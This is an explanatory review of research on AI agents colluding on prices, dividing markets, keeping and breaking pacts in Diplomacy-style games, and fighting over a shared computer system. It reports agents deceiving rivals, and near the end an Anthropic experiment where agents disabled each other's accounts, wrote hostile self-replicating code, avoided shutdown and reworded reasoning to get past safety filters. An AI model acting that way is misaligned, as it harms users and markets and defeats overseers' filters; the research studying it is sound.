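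Agents also make such offers in longer, less tidy simulations. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,583 emails between agents running rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor forbade collusion or deception. In one email, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent invited a Gemini 3 Pro agent to join others in charging $2.50 for standard snacks and $3 for water.

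Li and colleagues classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, a category that includes threats, manipulation, false claims, and offers to coordinate prices, territories or output. False claims were much more common than collusion. An agent that lies about its prices or stock gives its rivals reason to distrust its promise to stay out of their territory. The vending machines were also at one location and served the same customers, so the agents had no obvious territories to divide.

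Anthropic's agents continued to collude after the researchers removed every direct channel, matching one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. They colluded on price rather than dividing the market. The board showed every agent the same price to copy, and because wholesale prices were identical, no agent had a particular niche to claim.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two language-model agents could reach unspoken collusion on prices, but five did not manage to within the length of the experiment. Coordination also failed when a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, because the program could not interpret the model's signals. Two language models of different sizes still coordinated, because the larger one tended to lead and the smaller to follow.

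The two studies' results could differ because of the listings board, the models or the rules of the game. Neither study tested whether several sellers can divide a market without talking. To do so, eight sellers would need at least eight niches that all of them recognised, and each would have to pick a different one.

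## Tests of whether AI agents punish a breach

When two firms keep to separate products, their sales cannot show whether either would punish the other for entering its market. Only an entry could show that, and neither firm enters while the division lasts.

In 2008, the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had Q-learning programs choose how much to sell. The programs kept prices high by selling less than in the Nash equilibrium, which Waltman and Kaymak called collusion. But Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, point out that the programs sold even less when they had no memory and took only the current round into account. Threats could not explain that, so the programs may have failed to learn the best strategy.

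Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments supports them. They think this distinction matters in practice because firms would soon drop a program that made large mistakes but would keep one whose high prices were close to its best strategy.

### Early evidence of punishment

Calvano and colleagues paired Q-learning programs that set prices simultaneously and could remember past prices. Several later studies use the same market. A unit costs $1 to make, two competing sellers would charge about $1.47 in the Nash equilibrium, and two sellers maximising their joint profit would charge about $1.92. The programs usually settled on prices somewhat below the joint-profit level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The programs learned this behaviour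 by trial and error, typically over hundreds of thousands of rounds.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that LLM agents also keep prices above the competitive level. Tran and Yu describe that study's evidence for punishment as indirect. An agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, the agents wrote about avoiding price wars, and the researchers restarted agents with implanted plans to see how the plans changed their behaviour.

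Tran and Yu object that prices also move together when no firm is punishing another. In this market, a firm that maximises only its current profit lowers its price by 29 to 44 cents for every dollar its rival cuts, because it would otherwise lose too many customers. They found the same statistical link between prices when they told gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, that only the current round counted.

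### Copying a market and making one agent cheat

Tran and Yu's test compares two versions of the same market:

1. They let the agents play for a while, then copy the whole market, including each agent's history and notes.
2. In the copy, they replace one agent's choice for a single round, for example with a price 10% lower.
3. They let both versions run on for several rounds, using the same random draws in each.
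4. They compare the rival's prices in the two versions, and check whether the cheating agent earned more or less than it did in the original.

Suppose both agents charge $1.81 and one is forced to cut its price to $1.63 in the copy. If its rival charges $1.63 in the next round of the copy but $1.81 in the same round of the original, the rival's response is 1, meaning it has matched the cut in full. Tran and Yu classify a response as enforcement if it is larger than that of a firm maximising its current profit and the cut is unprofitable.

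The shared random draws matter because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. When Tran and Yu copied a market without forcing anything, rivals using models run on the researchers' own servers made the same choice in both versions 94% to 98% of the time. The figure was only 23% to 45% for a model they reached through OpenAI's service, which does not guarantee repeatable answers. This makes the results for such models noisier but does not bias them.

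The test detected punishment where the researchers knew it existed. When instructions told agents running Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer a price cut with a round at the competitive price, the agents responded by 1.72. Q-learning programs like those of Calvano and colleagues responded by 1.3, and the cheating program lost money.

It also exposed a case that only looked like a cartel. In a second game, agents privately learn what an asset is worth and place orders for it. Large orders move the price against everyone, so two traders can earn more if both order less. Two copies of a trained model earned about 1.15 times the competitive profit, roughly what a cartel would earn. But neither copy reacted when the other cheated, and the model ordered the same amount when it was the only informed trader. It had learned to order a quantity equal to the asset value it was shown.

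### What agents learn from the rivals they train against

Tran and Yu trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they led to higher profits. They varied the rival it trained against, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced a 10% price cut. In the first run of each kind, they found:

| Rival during training | Price charged by the two copies | Response per dollar of the cut | Did the cut pay? |
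|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model | $1.50 | None | No |
| A program that copies the model's last price | $2.00 | None | Yes |
| A program that often undercuts the model | $2.00 | $1.00 | No |

The model trained against its own copies learned to add 50 cents to its cost and ignore its rival. Cutting its price would not have raised its profit, because prices were already close to the competitive level. The model had not learned how the market worked. When Tran and Yu restated all costs and prices in a unit ten times smaller, so that a cost of 1 became 10, it still added about half a unit, although the competitive markup was now 4.73.

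The second model was trained against a rival that matched any price cut, so it learned to keep its price high. It never learned to match cuts because that rival never cut first. When two copies of this model compete, both charge a high price, and either could profit by undercutting the other.

The third model trained against a program that charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10% to 25% in about half the rounds. The program always returned to the monopoly price, so the model could profit by copying the program's last price. Copying did not stop the program from undercutting, but it does deter a copy of the model from doing so, because the model responds with an equal cut that tends to persist. The second and third pairs charged the same price and earned almost the same profits, about 1.5 times the competitive level, so nobody could have distinguished them by their results.

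Only four of the third model's nine training runs produced copies that enforced the high price, two of them narrowly. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly lie between 14% and 79%. Even in a pair that enforced the price, small cuts could raise profit, though cuts of 20% lost money. The copies charged $2.00, which is above the $1.92 that maximizes their joint profit, so a 5% cut to $1.90 brought both closer to that maximum if the rival matched it.

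Only a price war could deter the training rival. If the model responded to cheating with a price at least 10 cents below both the rival's cheating price and the competitive price, the rival stopped cheating for ten rounds. A price war early in a session would have been profitable, but no language model learned to start one unaided. In each of the nine runs, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. Matching the rival's price was easier to discover because the prompt showed the rival's last price but not the price needed for a price war.

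Tran and Yu then forced the model to start a price war in one of every ten responses to a cheat. The model learned to fight price wars in all four runs, but in three of them its copies did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it. In 49 of 50 runs, Q-learning programs, which try every available price, learned to fight price wars without help, but they needed about thirty times as much experience.

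An agent that has left a market may have similar trouble learning to retaliate there. After many rounds of not selling a product, it would have to start selling it again at a cost disadvantage, and agents that rarely try this will rarely learn that it deters others.

### Agents that only follow a prompt

Tran and Yu also tested nine pricing agents that had been given a prompt but no training in the game. One, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, while a firm maximising its current profit would have followed only 37% of the cut. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level.

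The agents wrote about retaliation much more often than they carried it out. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and the open models did so in up to 16% of theirs, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. In the trading game, Qwen3-8B agents that could send each other one message per round mostly proposed acting together. None threatened the other agent or reacted when it cheated. The GPT-4.1 agent that watched for retaliation in Lin and colleagues' market may therefore not have planned to retaliate itself, but it could still have stayed out because it expected its rival to retaliate.

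These results do not rule out punishment by stronger agents. Tran and Yu trained models with at most 4 billion parameters and did not test the leading models of developers other than OpenAI. Of the models they accessed through OpenAI's service, they tested only GPT-5.2 for punishment at a high level of reasoning effort. GPT-5.2 kept memory files, so they can't tell whether its behaviour came from the model or the files. A one-round cut can miss an agent that punishes only repeated or large breaches. Both games put the agents in a shared market, so the results don't show how an agent would respond to a rival entering its territory.

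### Patience, information and the number of sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* varies conditions that should affect prices if punishment is what keeps them high, but it never forces an agent to cheat. Its agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, in the same $1.47 market. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

The researchers set an agent's patience by putting a discount factor in its prompt. Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level, and two with a discount factor of 0 charged the competitive price. With one patient and one impatient agent, prices ended about 10% above the competitive level. Trigger strategies work only if both firms are patient enough, which explains why the mixed pair's prices were lower than the patient pair's but not why they stayed above the competitive level.

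Hiding the rival's past prices from one of two patient agents reduced the rise to 7%. The study's model explains this through the chance of detection. If a rival notices a breach with probability ρ, the lowest discount factor that sustains collusion is

(D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N))

where C, D and N are, as before, the profits from keeping to the arrangement, breaching it and competing openly. In Lin and colleagues' market, the threshold for a division would rise from 0.36 to 0.53 if a firm had only an even chance of noticing an entrant. But the price drop in the experiment does not prove that the agents feared detection less. The agent without the data simply held its price at about $1.60, and the other learned to undercut it slightly.

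Adding sellers had a large effect. The study reports that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. However, it measures every rise from $1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. Its own demand formula gives a lower competitive price when there are more of them:

| Sellers | Final price | Reported rise | Competitive price for that number | Rise from that price |
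|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Collusion still weakened sharply with more than three sellers, but five sellers were further from open competition than the reported 3% suggests. The $1.51 is the average across runs of the lowest price in the final round, because the five sellers' prices never settled.

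A patient language model and a Q-learning program also failed to collude when paired. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning. The language model repeatedly tried to hold a steady price, but the program kept jumping between prices.

In a smaller set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents raised prices by 57%. When told to avoid collusion, they lowered prices almost to cost, well below the competitive level. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues banned market division in their agents' prompts, with much less effect.

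The study measures only prices, on the grounds that buyers suffer from high prices whatever reasoning produced them. That is a good reason to measure harm by prices, but the right remedy still depends on why prices are high. For example, hiding sales data might weaken a market division that depends on detecting entrants, but would do little to one in which neither firm has thought of entering the other's market.

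### High prices that need no punishment

High prices can also last without threats or mistakes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers who start one after the other. The first uses a learning algorithm with a "no-regret" guarantee: over time, it earns about as much as it would have by always charging the best single price against the same rival prices. The second chooses fixed probabilities for its prices, so it never reacts to what the first seller does.

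For example, suppose production costs nothing, buyers pay up to $1, and the cheaper seller takes every customer. The second seller charges $1 in 60% of rounds and 50 cents in the rest. If the first charges 99 cents, it makes the sale 60% of the time and earns about 59 cents a round. If it charges 49 cents, it always makes the sale but earns only 49 cents. It therefore learns to charge 99 cents. The second seller then makes the sale only when it charges 50 cents, which earns it an average of 20 cents a round. Buyers pay about 79 cents on average, although open competition would bring the price down almost to zero.

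The second seller cannot punish the first, because its prices do not depend on what the first does. If it always charged 98 cents, the first seller's algorithm would learn to undercut it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers earn a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue under such arrangements, and that some of these arrangements are Nash equilibria in the choice of algorithm. They conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without explicit threats. They also prove, however, that in the simple market where the cheaper seller gets every customer, prices become competitive when both sellers use certain common no-regret algorithms.

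Tran and Yu's test would probably find no enforcement in the example, because one unusual round would barely affect an algorithm that learns from a long history. The algorithm would eventually respond if the second seller's prices changed persistently. Whether that response counts as punishment depends partly on the definition, since the algorithm is only adjusting its prices to increase its own profit. AI agents that divide territory could likewise ignore one intrusion but respond to repeated ones, so one ignored intrusion would not prove that the boundary was about to collapse.

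### Training agents not to retaliate

If punishment does sustain collusion, developers could train agents not to punish. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes a method called CURB, which compares how an agent behaves after its rival has cooperated with how it behaves after its rival has defected. The difference is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the agent chooses each action equally often in both cases and 1 if its choices never overlap. Training then uses the reward

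profit − λ × distance

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the pricing experiments, the method counts a price below the recent median as a defection.

For two players, the paper proves that a sufficiently large λ rules out any equilibrium that depends on punishment. Both agents could still keep their prices high without reacting to each other. To prevent that, CURB adds to the training made-up experiences in which the agent undercuts its rival and the rival does not respond.

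The researchers tried CURB on Q-learning programs in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. Without CURB, the programs earned 88% of the possible gain from competitive to monopoly profit. With CURB and λ at 0.2, they earned less than 1%. The penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, and the made-up experiences alone had almost no effect. With three sellers, λ had to be 0.5 to bring profits close to the competitive level.

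The researchers also forced one program to undercut the other. Rivals trained without the penalty lowered their prices too, and both programs' prices recovered within a few rounds, while rivals trained with a penalty of 0.5 did not respond to the price cut. CURB also reduced collusion among agents that used small neural networks, but the researchers did not test it on language models.

Applying CURB to a market division would mean treating entry into another agent's market as the defection. An agent trained this way would stop retaliating in the intruder's market, but the penalty would also apply to ordinary competitive responses, such as cutting output when a new seller arrives. Firms would have little reason to adopt CURB voluntarily, since they would lose the profits of collusion.

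### A forced entry into the rival's market

Researchers could test a division directly by applying Tran and Yu's method to a market like Lin and colleagues', with production costs of $40 and $50. Once two agents had each kept to one product for some time, the researchers would copy the market. In the copy, they would make one agent sell 20 units of its rival's product for one round while still selling 60 of its own. That agent would gain $200, and its rival would lose $600.

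The rival's response in its home market needs a different benchmark from the one used in pricing games. A firm that maximises its current profit and expects the intruder to sell another 20 units would cut its own output from 60 units to 50. Raising output instead would suggest punishment, but it would hurt the intruder only if the intruder came back.

The rival would hurt the intruder either way by entering its market. If the rival sold 20 units there in the next round, the intruder's profit would fall by $600. If the intruder's discount factor was above one third, that loss would outweigh the $200 it gained, even if the two firms then kept taking turns to invade each other. The rival would also earn an extra $200 by entering, and could have done so at any time, so its behavior in the copy must be compared with its behavior in the original market. If it entered only in the copy, the intrusion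 must have prompted the entry, although the rival might only have learned from the intrusion that entry is profitable.

The intruder's next choices would help show whether it had stayed out of the rival's market because it did not know about the profit, which price-cutting tests do not show. If it saw the extra $200 in its results and kept selling there before the rival had responded, it probably had not known. If it withdrew immediately, ignorance would be a less likely explanation, although an agent confused by finding a sale it never planned in its records might also return to its old plan. Researchers could check for this by repeating the test with agents that know they sometimes make mistakes.

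The test would also need agents instructed to retaliate, to confirm that it can detect retaliation. Other agents should be told that only the current round counts, to show how they behave without concern for the future. Some entries should last several rounds, in case the rival ignores an entry that lasts only one. The researchers should repeat the test with equal costs of $50 and a forced entry of 25 units, since neither firm could then return to a product it makes more cheaply.

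## Non-aggression pacts between AI players in strategy games

In strategy games, players promise to stay out of each other's territory and some attack anyway, so researchers can study broken pacts without forcing a violation. The game record includes the promise, the attack and what the victim did next.

Much of this work uses the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each control one power on a map of Europe, and a player wins by capturing 18 of the 34 cities known as supply centres. In each turn, according to *Should I Trust You?* (2025), players talk in private, two at a time, and then all reveal their orders at once. A unit can support another player's unit and help it overcome resistance, so players gain from having allies. But the rules don't make promises binding, and only one player can win.

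### Agents that agree to restrict their own moves

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues started with agents that played Diplomacy without talking and had learned by imitating human games, then by reinforcement learning. The researchers let pairs of these agents agree to contracts that restricted what both could do on the next turn.

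In one version, the only contract available was called Peace. It barred each party from moving into a province the other occupied, entering or holding a supply centre the other owned, or helping anyone else do so. It took effect only if both agents proposed it, and it lasted for one turn. Apart from the duration, its terms were close to what Britain and Germany promised each other in 1890.

In the other version, each agent could propose an exact set of moves for itself and a partner. Each agent then chose one of the proposals that involved it, and two agents had a deal only if they chose the same one. In both versions, the agents judged each contract by simulating the next turn with and without it.

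When contracts were binding, agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not negotiate. Peace contracts, in which agents promised only to stay out of each other's territory, helped much less. Agents that could make them won at most 1.56 times as often as agents that could not negotiate.

The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. The more sophisticated of these agents assumed that their partners would keep to the contract and looked for the best move against them. They won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

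Kramár and colleagues tried two defences against agents that broke deals. Some agents refused to make any more deals with a player that had cheated them. This greatly reduced the cheats' advantage and sometimes eliminated it. Other agents punished the cheat for the rest of the game, choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the cheat's. When these punishers were in the majority, they won more often than the cheats.

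The researchers also designed a cheat that kept all its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds so that the cheat would win as often as possible against six punishers. With Peace contracts, the best version won only 1.7% more often than the punishers, and it kept 99.8% of its contracts.

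That percentage overstates how safe an ally the cheat was. Each contract covers one turn, so eighty turns of peace followed by a betrayal count as eighty contracts kept and one broken. In the few games where the cheat broke a contract, it did so around turn 82 on average, and those games lasted about 101 turns. It won 53% of them, although it may already have been ahead when it broke the contract.

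The late timing fits the last-round problem, since a victim has little time to punish a breach near the end. Human players also often keep their promises until one crucial late betrayal, but the cheat's timing probably did not come from imitating them, because the researchers set its thresholds only by what won games.

Punishment does not make honesty completely stable either. A punisher lowers its own chance of winning, so it may do better by leaving punishment to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers was only close to an equilibrium, and further learning could gradually make it less cooperative. They suggest that playing many games against the same opponents might strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

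### Promises in ordinary language

Cicero, a Diplomacy agent that Meta introduced in 2022, negotiated with people in English. Its makers said it was largely honest and would never intentionally backstab an ally. *AI Deception* (2023) reports, based on game transcripts, that Cicero broke deals and betrayed allies who no longer helped it win.

A program can easily check whether an agent kept a contract that lists the permitted moves. With a promise in English, somebody first has to decide what the player promised. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, gave this job to GPT-4o. They had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy without special training, and followed four of them as France for eight games each. GPT-4o picked out France's promises and compared each one with France's next set of orders. The models broke these shares of their promises:

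| Model | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

All four models were most reliable when they had promised not to interfere. They didn't necessarily value their pacts, since a player can keep such a promise by doing nothing, and some models often did nothing. Before the researchers rewrote its prompt to encourage attacks, Mistral-Small told its units to hold their positions in 59% of its orders. A promise of support requires a correct order, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. GPT-4o counted a failure to act as a breach, so some of the broken promises in the last two columns were probably mistakes.

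The rates in the table cover only the next set of orders, so even the lowest would make a long pact fragile. If a player renewed its promise every turn, with the same independent risk of breaking it each time, about one pact in three would survive ten turns at a risk of 10%, and only about one in 35 at a risk of 30%. More would survive if some pacts were much safer than others, which is likely.

The rates are also rough. Duffy and colleagues tested the judging by running GPT-4o on 50 messages at three levels of randomness, and the runs agreed 84% of the time. GPT-4o's judgments were mostly consistent, but a person might read the promises differently.

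A breach rate also doesn't show who benefited. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) examines language models that make public promises before one-round games, and finds that the models readily break these promises out of self-interest. It classifies each breach by how it affects the agent and the group, which separates breaches that help everyone from those that exploit the other players.

Good relations may limit how much territory a player gains. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other powers even as its army grew. It outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when players could not talk, but by only 0.65 points when they could, a difference that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that friendly relations made o3 less likely to take land from its allies. The scores could also mean that Kimi-K2 gained more from negotiating.

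Players can reach some understanding without talking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Diplodocus, another Meta agent, signalled cooperation through moves with no direct tactical purpose. Such signals are easy to misread. In the silent version of Diplomacy, players often see an early move into another power's home centre as an act of war.

### What training did to talk of pacts

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a large version of Qwen3 to play Diplomacy and studied how its behaviour changed over 25 rounds of training. They ran the game transcripts through a second model and used a sparse autoencoder to separate that model's internal activity into recognisable patterns. They then looked for patterns that became stronger or weaker during training.

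Among other changes, the agent increasingly proposed non-aggression pacts in the language of treaties and divided the map into "your" area and "my" area. In one message, France acknowledged Russia's dominance from Sweden to St Petersburg and said it had no interests in Scandinavia.

The evidence is much stronger for talk of spheres than for talk of pacts. Yan and colleagues showed people pairs of short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. Telling people that talk of spheres increases with training raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, to 100%. The equivalent hint about formal pacts lowered accuracy to a third. Each hint was tested on only five pairs, so one or two unusual passages could have changed the result.

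The agent also played better by the end of this training run, but its talk of spheres may not have been the reason. Yan and colleagues tested ten behaviours that had increased with training, including pacts and spheres, by describing them in a prompt to an untrained Qwen3 model. The model's average score rose by 14%, from 38.2 to 43.7. However, the prompt also encouraged ultimatums, threats of force and risky openings, and the researchers did not test any of the ten behaviours separately.

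Even the combined effect is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value of 0.006 from ten games with the prompt and ten without, but the published averages and spreads produce that value only with twenty games of each kind. With ten of each, the difference narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold.

The agent's reward scheme may explain some of the increase in treaty talk. The agent earned a small bonus for every message it sent while players were planning moves, and it learned to send duplicates. It also increasingly posed as Napoleon and used royal titles, so it may have picked up the language of treaties as part of the role.

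Many of the pacts would have required France to give up very little. In the paper's examples, France gives up claims in Scandinavia and offers neutrality to Turkey, both far from its borders. Toward Germany, its neighbour, it became more aggressive and more likely to refuse a demilitarised zone. An agent that gives up claims only to places it cannot reach would stay out of them even without a pact.

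The study did not measure how often the agent kept its pacts. A language model that summarised the games suggested the agent increasingly proposed peace just before attacking, but people given this hint became worse at telling late passages from early ones.

### Making and breaking alliances in a conquest game

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler game, inspired by Risk, that depends more on negotiation and less on spatial planning. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret goal of controlling two regions at opposite corners of the map, and the first to reach its goal wins. Players can see only their own territories and those next to them.

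Each turn, a player can start one private conversation of up to eight messages. It can also put troops on another player's territory to help that player. The agents were instructed that deals were non-binding and that only one player could win.

The researchers used six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families, and also had 40 people play against them. The agents made deals in 94% of their negotiations. People made deals in 73.5% of theirs according to the paper's tables, but 83.5% according to one passage. The agents' deals were also more complicated, averaging 2.25 separate agreements compared with 1.52 for people. These included promises not to attack, to share information and to send troops.

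Agents kept 70% of their agreements and people kept 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest estimated strength, kept 78%, significantly more than people did. It also sent deceptive messages in 31% of its negotiations, compared with 20% for the mixed group of agents, so a player that keeps more of its promises is not necessarily more honest. The rates of kept agreements combine non-aggression pacts with every other kind of promise, so they can't show whether promises to stay out were more reliable than the rest, as they were in Diplomacy.

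Alliances could change quickly. In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted, then allied with both Blue and Green. On turn 6, Yellow persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow, but Yellow pretended to forgive Blue and renewed the alliance to get Blue's support. On turn 17, Yellow betrayed Blue and won.

To find out what helped agents win, O'Neill and colleagues changed how they negotiated and replayed the same 162 starting positions:

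| Change | Games won | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | – |
| Stay with one partner | 16.7% | 77.0% |
| Demand better terms | 30.9% | 63.9% |
| Ask for troops | 30.9% | 69.6% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% |

An agent that could not negotiate did badly, partly because its opponents could still make deals with one another. Agents that stayed with one partner were more reliable but won less often, though the drop could be chance. Agents told to deceive won more often. They deceived in 83% of their negotiations, up from 21%, but the share of agreements they kept fell by only about eight percentage points, so their extra wins may have come more from misleading other players than from breaking agreements. Agents that asked for troops won almost as often as the deceptive agents and stayed about as reliable as before.

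In both of these games, a player loses if an ally wins. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes betrayal as necessary for mastering Diplomacy, because players need alliances but each is trying to win alone. By contrast, two firms that divide a market can both keep earning money while the division lasts. Betrayals in these games are therefore weak evidence that AI systems would break a division from which both could keep profiting. Kept promises are also hard to interpret, because a player may be planning to betray its ally later.

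Language models have probably also been trained on a lot of writing about how people play such games, including advice on when to betray an ally. An agent that breaks a pact may be following that advice without working out whether the betrayal benefits it.

### Territory in a world without a winner

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulation that no agent can win. Twenty LLM agents start on a 50-by-50 grid and must find food to survive. They can talk, reproduce, leave notes for others, and give energy to their neighbours or take it from them. Each lives for at most 100 steps. A separate language model read the logs and labelled behaviour such as sharing, aggression and claiming territory.

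Territorial behaviour was most common when food was plentiful, at 0.055 instances per agent, or about one for every 18 agents. Territorial conflict within communities was also notable in this condition, at 0.233 on the study's normalised scale. According to the paper, plentiful food reduced the pressure to survive and encouraged agents to defend local areas instead of cooperating.

Agents in the plentiful world also remembered the last 20 steps, while those in the main scarce-food version remembered only one. Memory alone probably doesn't explain the result, because a version with scarce food and the longer memory had less territorial behaviour. But food was also spread evenly in the plentiful world and concentrated in a few places in the scarce one, so the amount of food may not be what mattered. Each version had only five runs, and territorial acts were rare in all of them.

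Claiming territory does not by itself make a non-interference agreement. One agent left a note that began "This area is under my control" and warned off trespassers, but the agent offered nothing in return. In the plentiful world, agents repeatedly targeted others that entered territory they were defending. This looks like enforcement, although whether it kept intruders away is unclear.

A dispute in the main scarce-food version came closer to a mutual separation. The agent being11 took energy from being14, which took energy back and warned that it would defend itself. Soon afterwards, being11 announced that it was going north to find resources and avoid conflict. Being14 replied that it was watching and would respond to any hostile action. The two agents moved apart without proposing a boundary, possibly because being14 had retaliated, but being11 was also looking for food and might have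 gone north anyway.

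## An experiment with AI agents given incompatible goals on one computer system

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents had to work on the same system, unlike the two quarrelling agents in TerraLingua, which had room on the grid to move apart. In each run, three copies of one Claude model each had their own virtual machine (a simulated computer). All three could reach a fourth machine, which held a backend (the part of an online service that runs on a server) written in Python. The researchers told one copy to move the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript, and told none of them about the others. Each run lasted up to four hours, and each model had 120 runs.

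Each of the three agents had a legitimate order, but no outcome could satisfy all three orders. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers also gave the agents full administrative rights, so any of them could shut out the others. Conflicting orders and such broad rights rarely occur together in ordinary use. The experiment can therefore show how such a conflict unfolds, but not how often one will occur.

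### From a misunderstanding to sabotage

All the models quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, but the other agents were just following their own instructions. Unlike the bluffing states in Fearon's model, the agents had no obvious reason to hide what they wanted, and a message such as "my user asked for Go" would have cleared up much of the confusion.

The agents began to protect their own work and sabotage one another's, with increasing aggression. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised hostile code as something harmless or as another agent's work. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware.

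At least some agents recognised that they were considering something harmful. One copy of Mythos Preview called locking out the others "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the service unusable. Its position resembled that of Fearon's gunslingers, because whichever agent revoked the others' access first could win outright, and an agent that held back risked being locked out.

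Agents can fight like this even when their orders are compatible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published two months before the experiment, describes a case from the company's internal monitoring. Several agents were solving mathematics problems, and faulty software sometimes started them in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many shut down the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Separate folders would have removed much of the cause. But some agents blamed automatic safety filters for the interruptions and changed the vocabulary of their reasoning to get past the filters. An agent that makes this mistake has no reason to propose dividing resources with the others.

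The company found only one such case in the traffic it monitored. It later wrote that behaviour in real-world deployment had inspired the experiment, but did not say what that behaviour was.

### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into those settled by force, passivity or truce, and those that never settled. The truces it describes took two main forms, which left control of the backend in different hands:

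| Ending | What happened | Who controlled the backend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent took away the others' access | The agent that kept its access |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue | The remaining agent |
| Truce by standing down | The agents agreed to stop fighting | Nobody, if all three waited for a person to decide |
| Truce by tournament | The agents agreed on a test | The winner |
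| Not settled | The conflict outlasted the run | Still in dispute |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, a company that sells code-checking software, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 60% of Opus 4.6's ended by force. Anthropic's text does not give these figures, so Hyrax may have read them off Anthropic's chart. If the figures are right, at most about 40% of either model's runs ended in a truce, and the true share was probably much lower, because dozens of the remaining runs never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled most of their runs within two hours.

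When agents stood down, they often apologized in writing for their sabotage, removed the hostile code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that it had behaved badly while its peers had "behaved with integrity".

Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model considers what the others are thinking and how they will react. It attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals. That is plausible, since an agent has no reason to negotiate if it mistakes a colleague with different orders for an attacker. But the experiment did not isolate this cause. The researchers could have tested it by telling some agents at the start that others had conflicting instructions. If Sonnet 4.6 had then reached truces as often as Mythos 5, the older model's problem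 would have been recognising the situation rather than negotiating.

Training could also explain the cooperation. A reader who shared Anthropic's results on the forum LessWrong could not tell whether the cooperation had emerged by itself or the company had deliberately trained for it. If Anthropic did train for it, the result may not apply to other developers' models, which may not have had such training.

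The gap between Mythos 5 and the older models is too large to be due to chance. However, all 120 runs repeated one situation, in which every agent faced copies of itself. A copy would probably accept an apology that it would write itself. A rival from another company might read the same apology as a trick, or use the opening to finish its own version.

Mythos 5 may also cooperate with copies of itself because it expects them to hold back when it does. Anthropic tested it on Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is linked to what somebody else has predicted or will do. The model was less likely than earlier models to treat its choice as unrelated to the other party's. To reason this way about a copy, an agent would have to know that it was facing one, and the Mythos Preview agent that worried about "real colleagues" may not have known.

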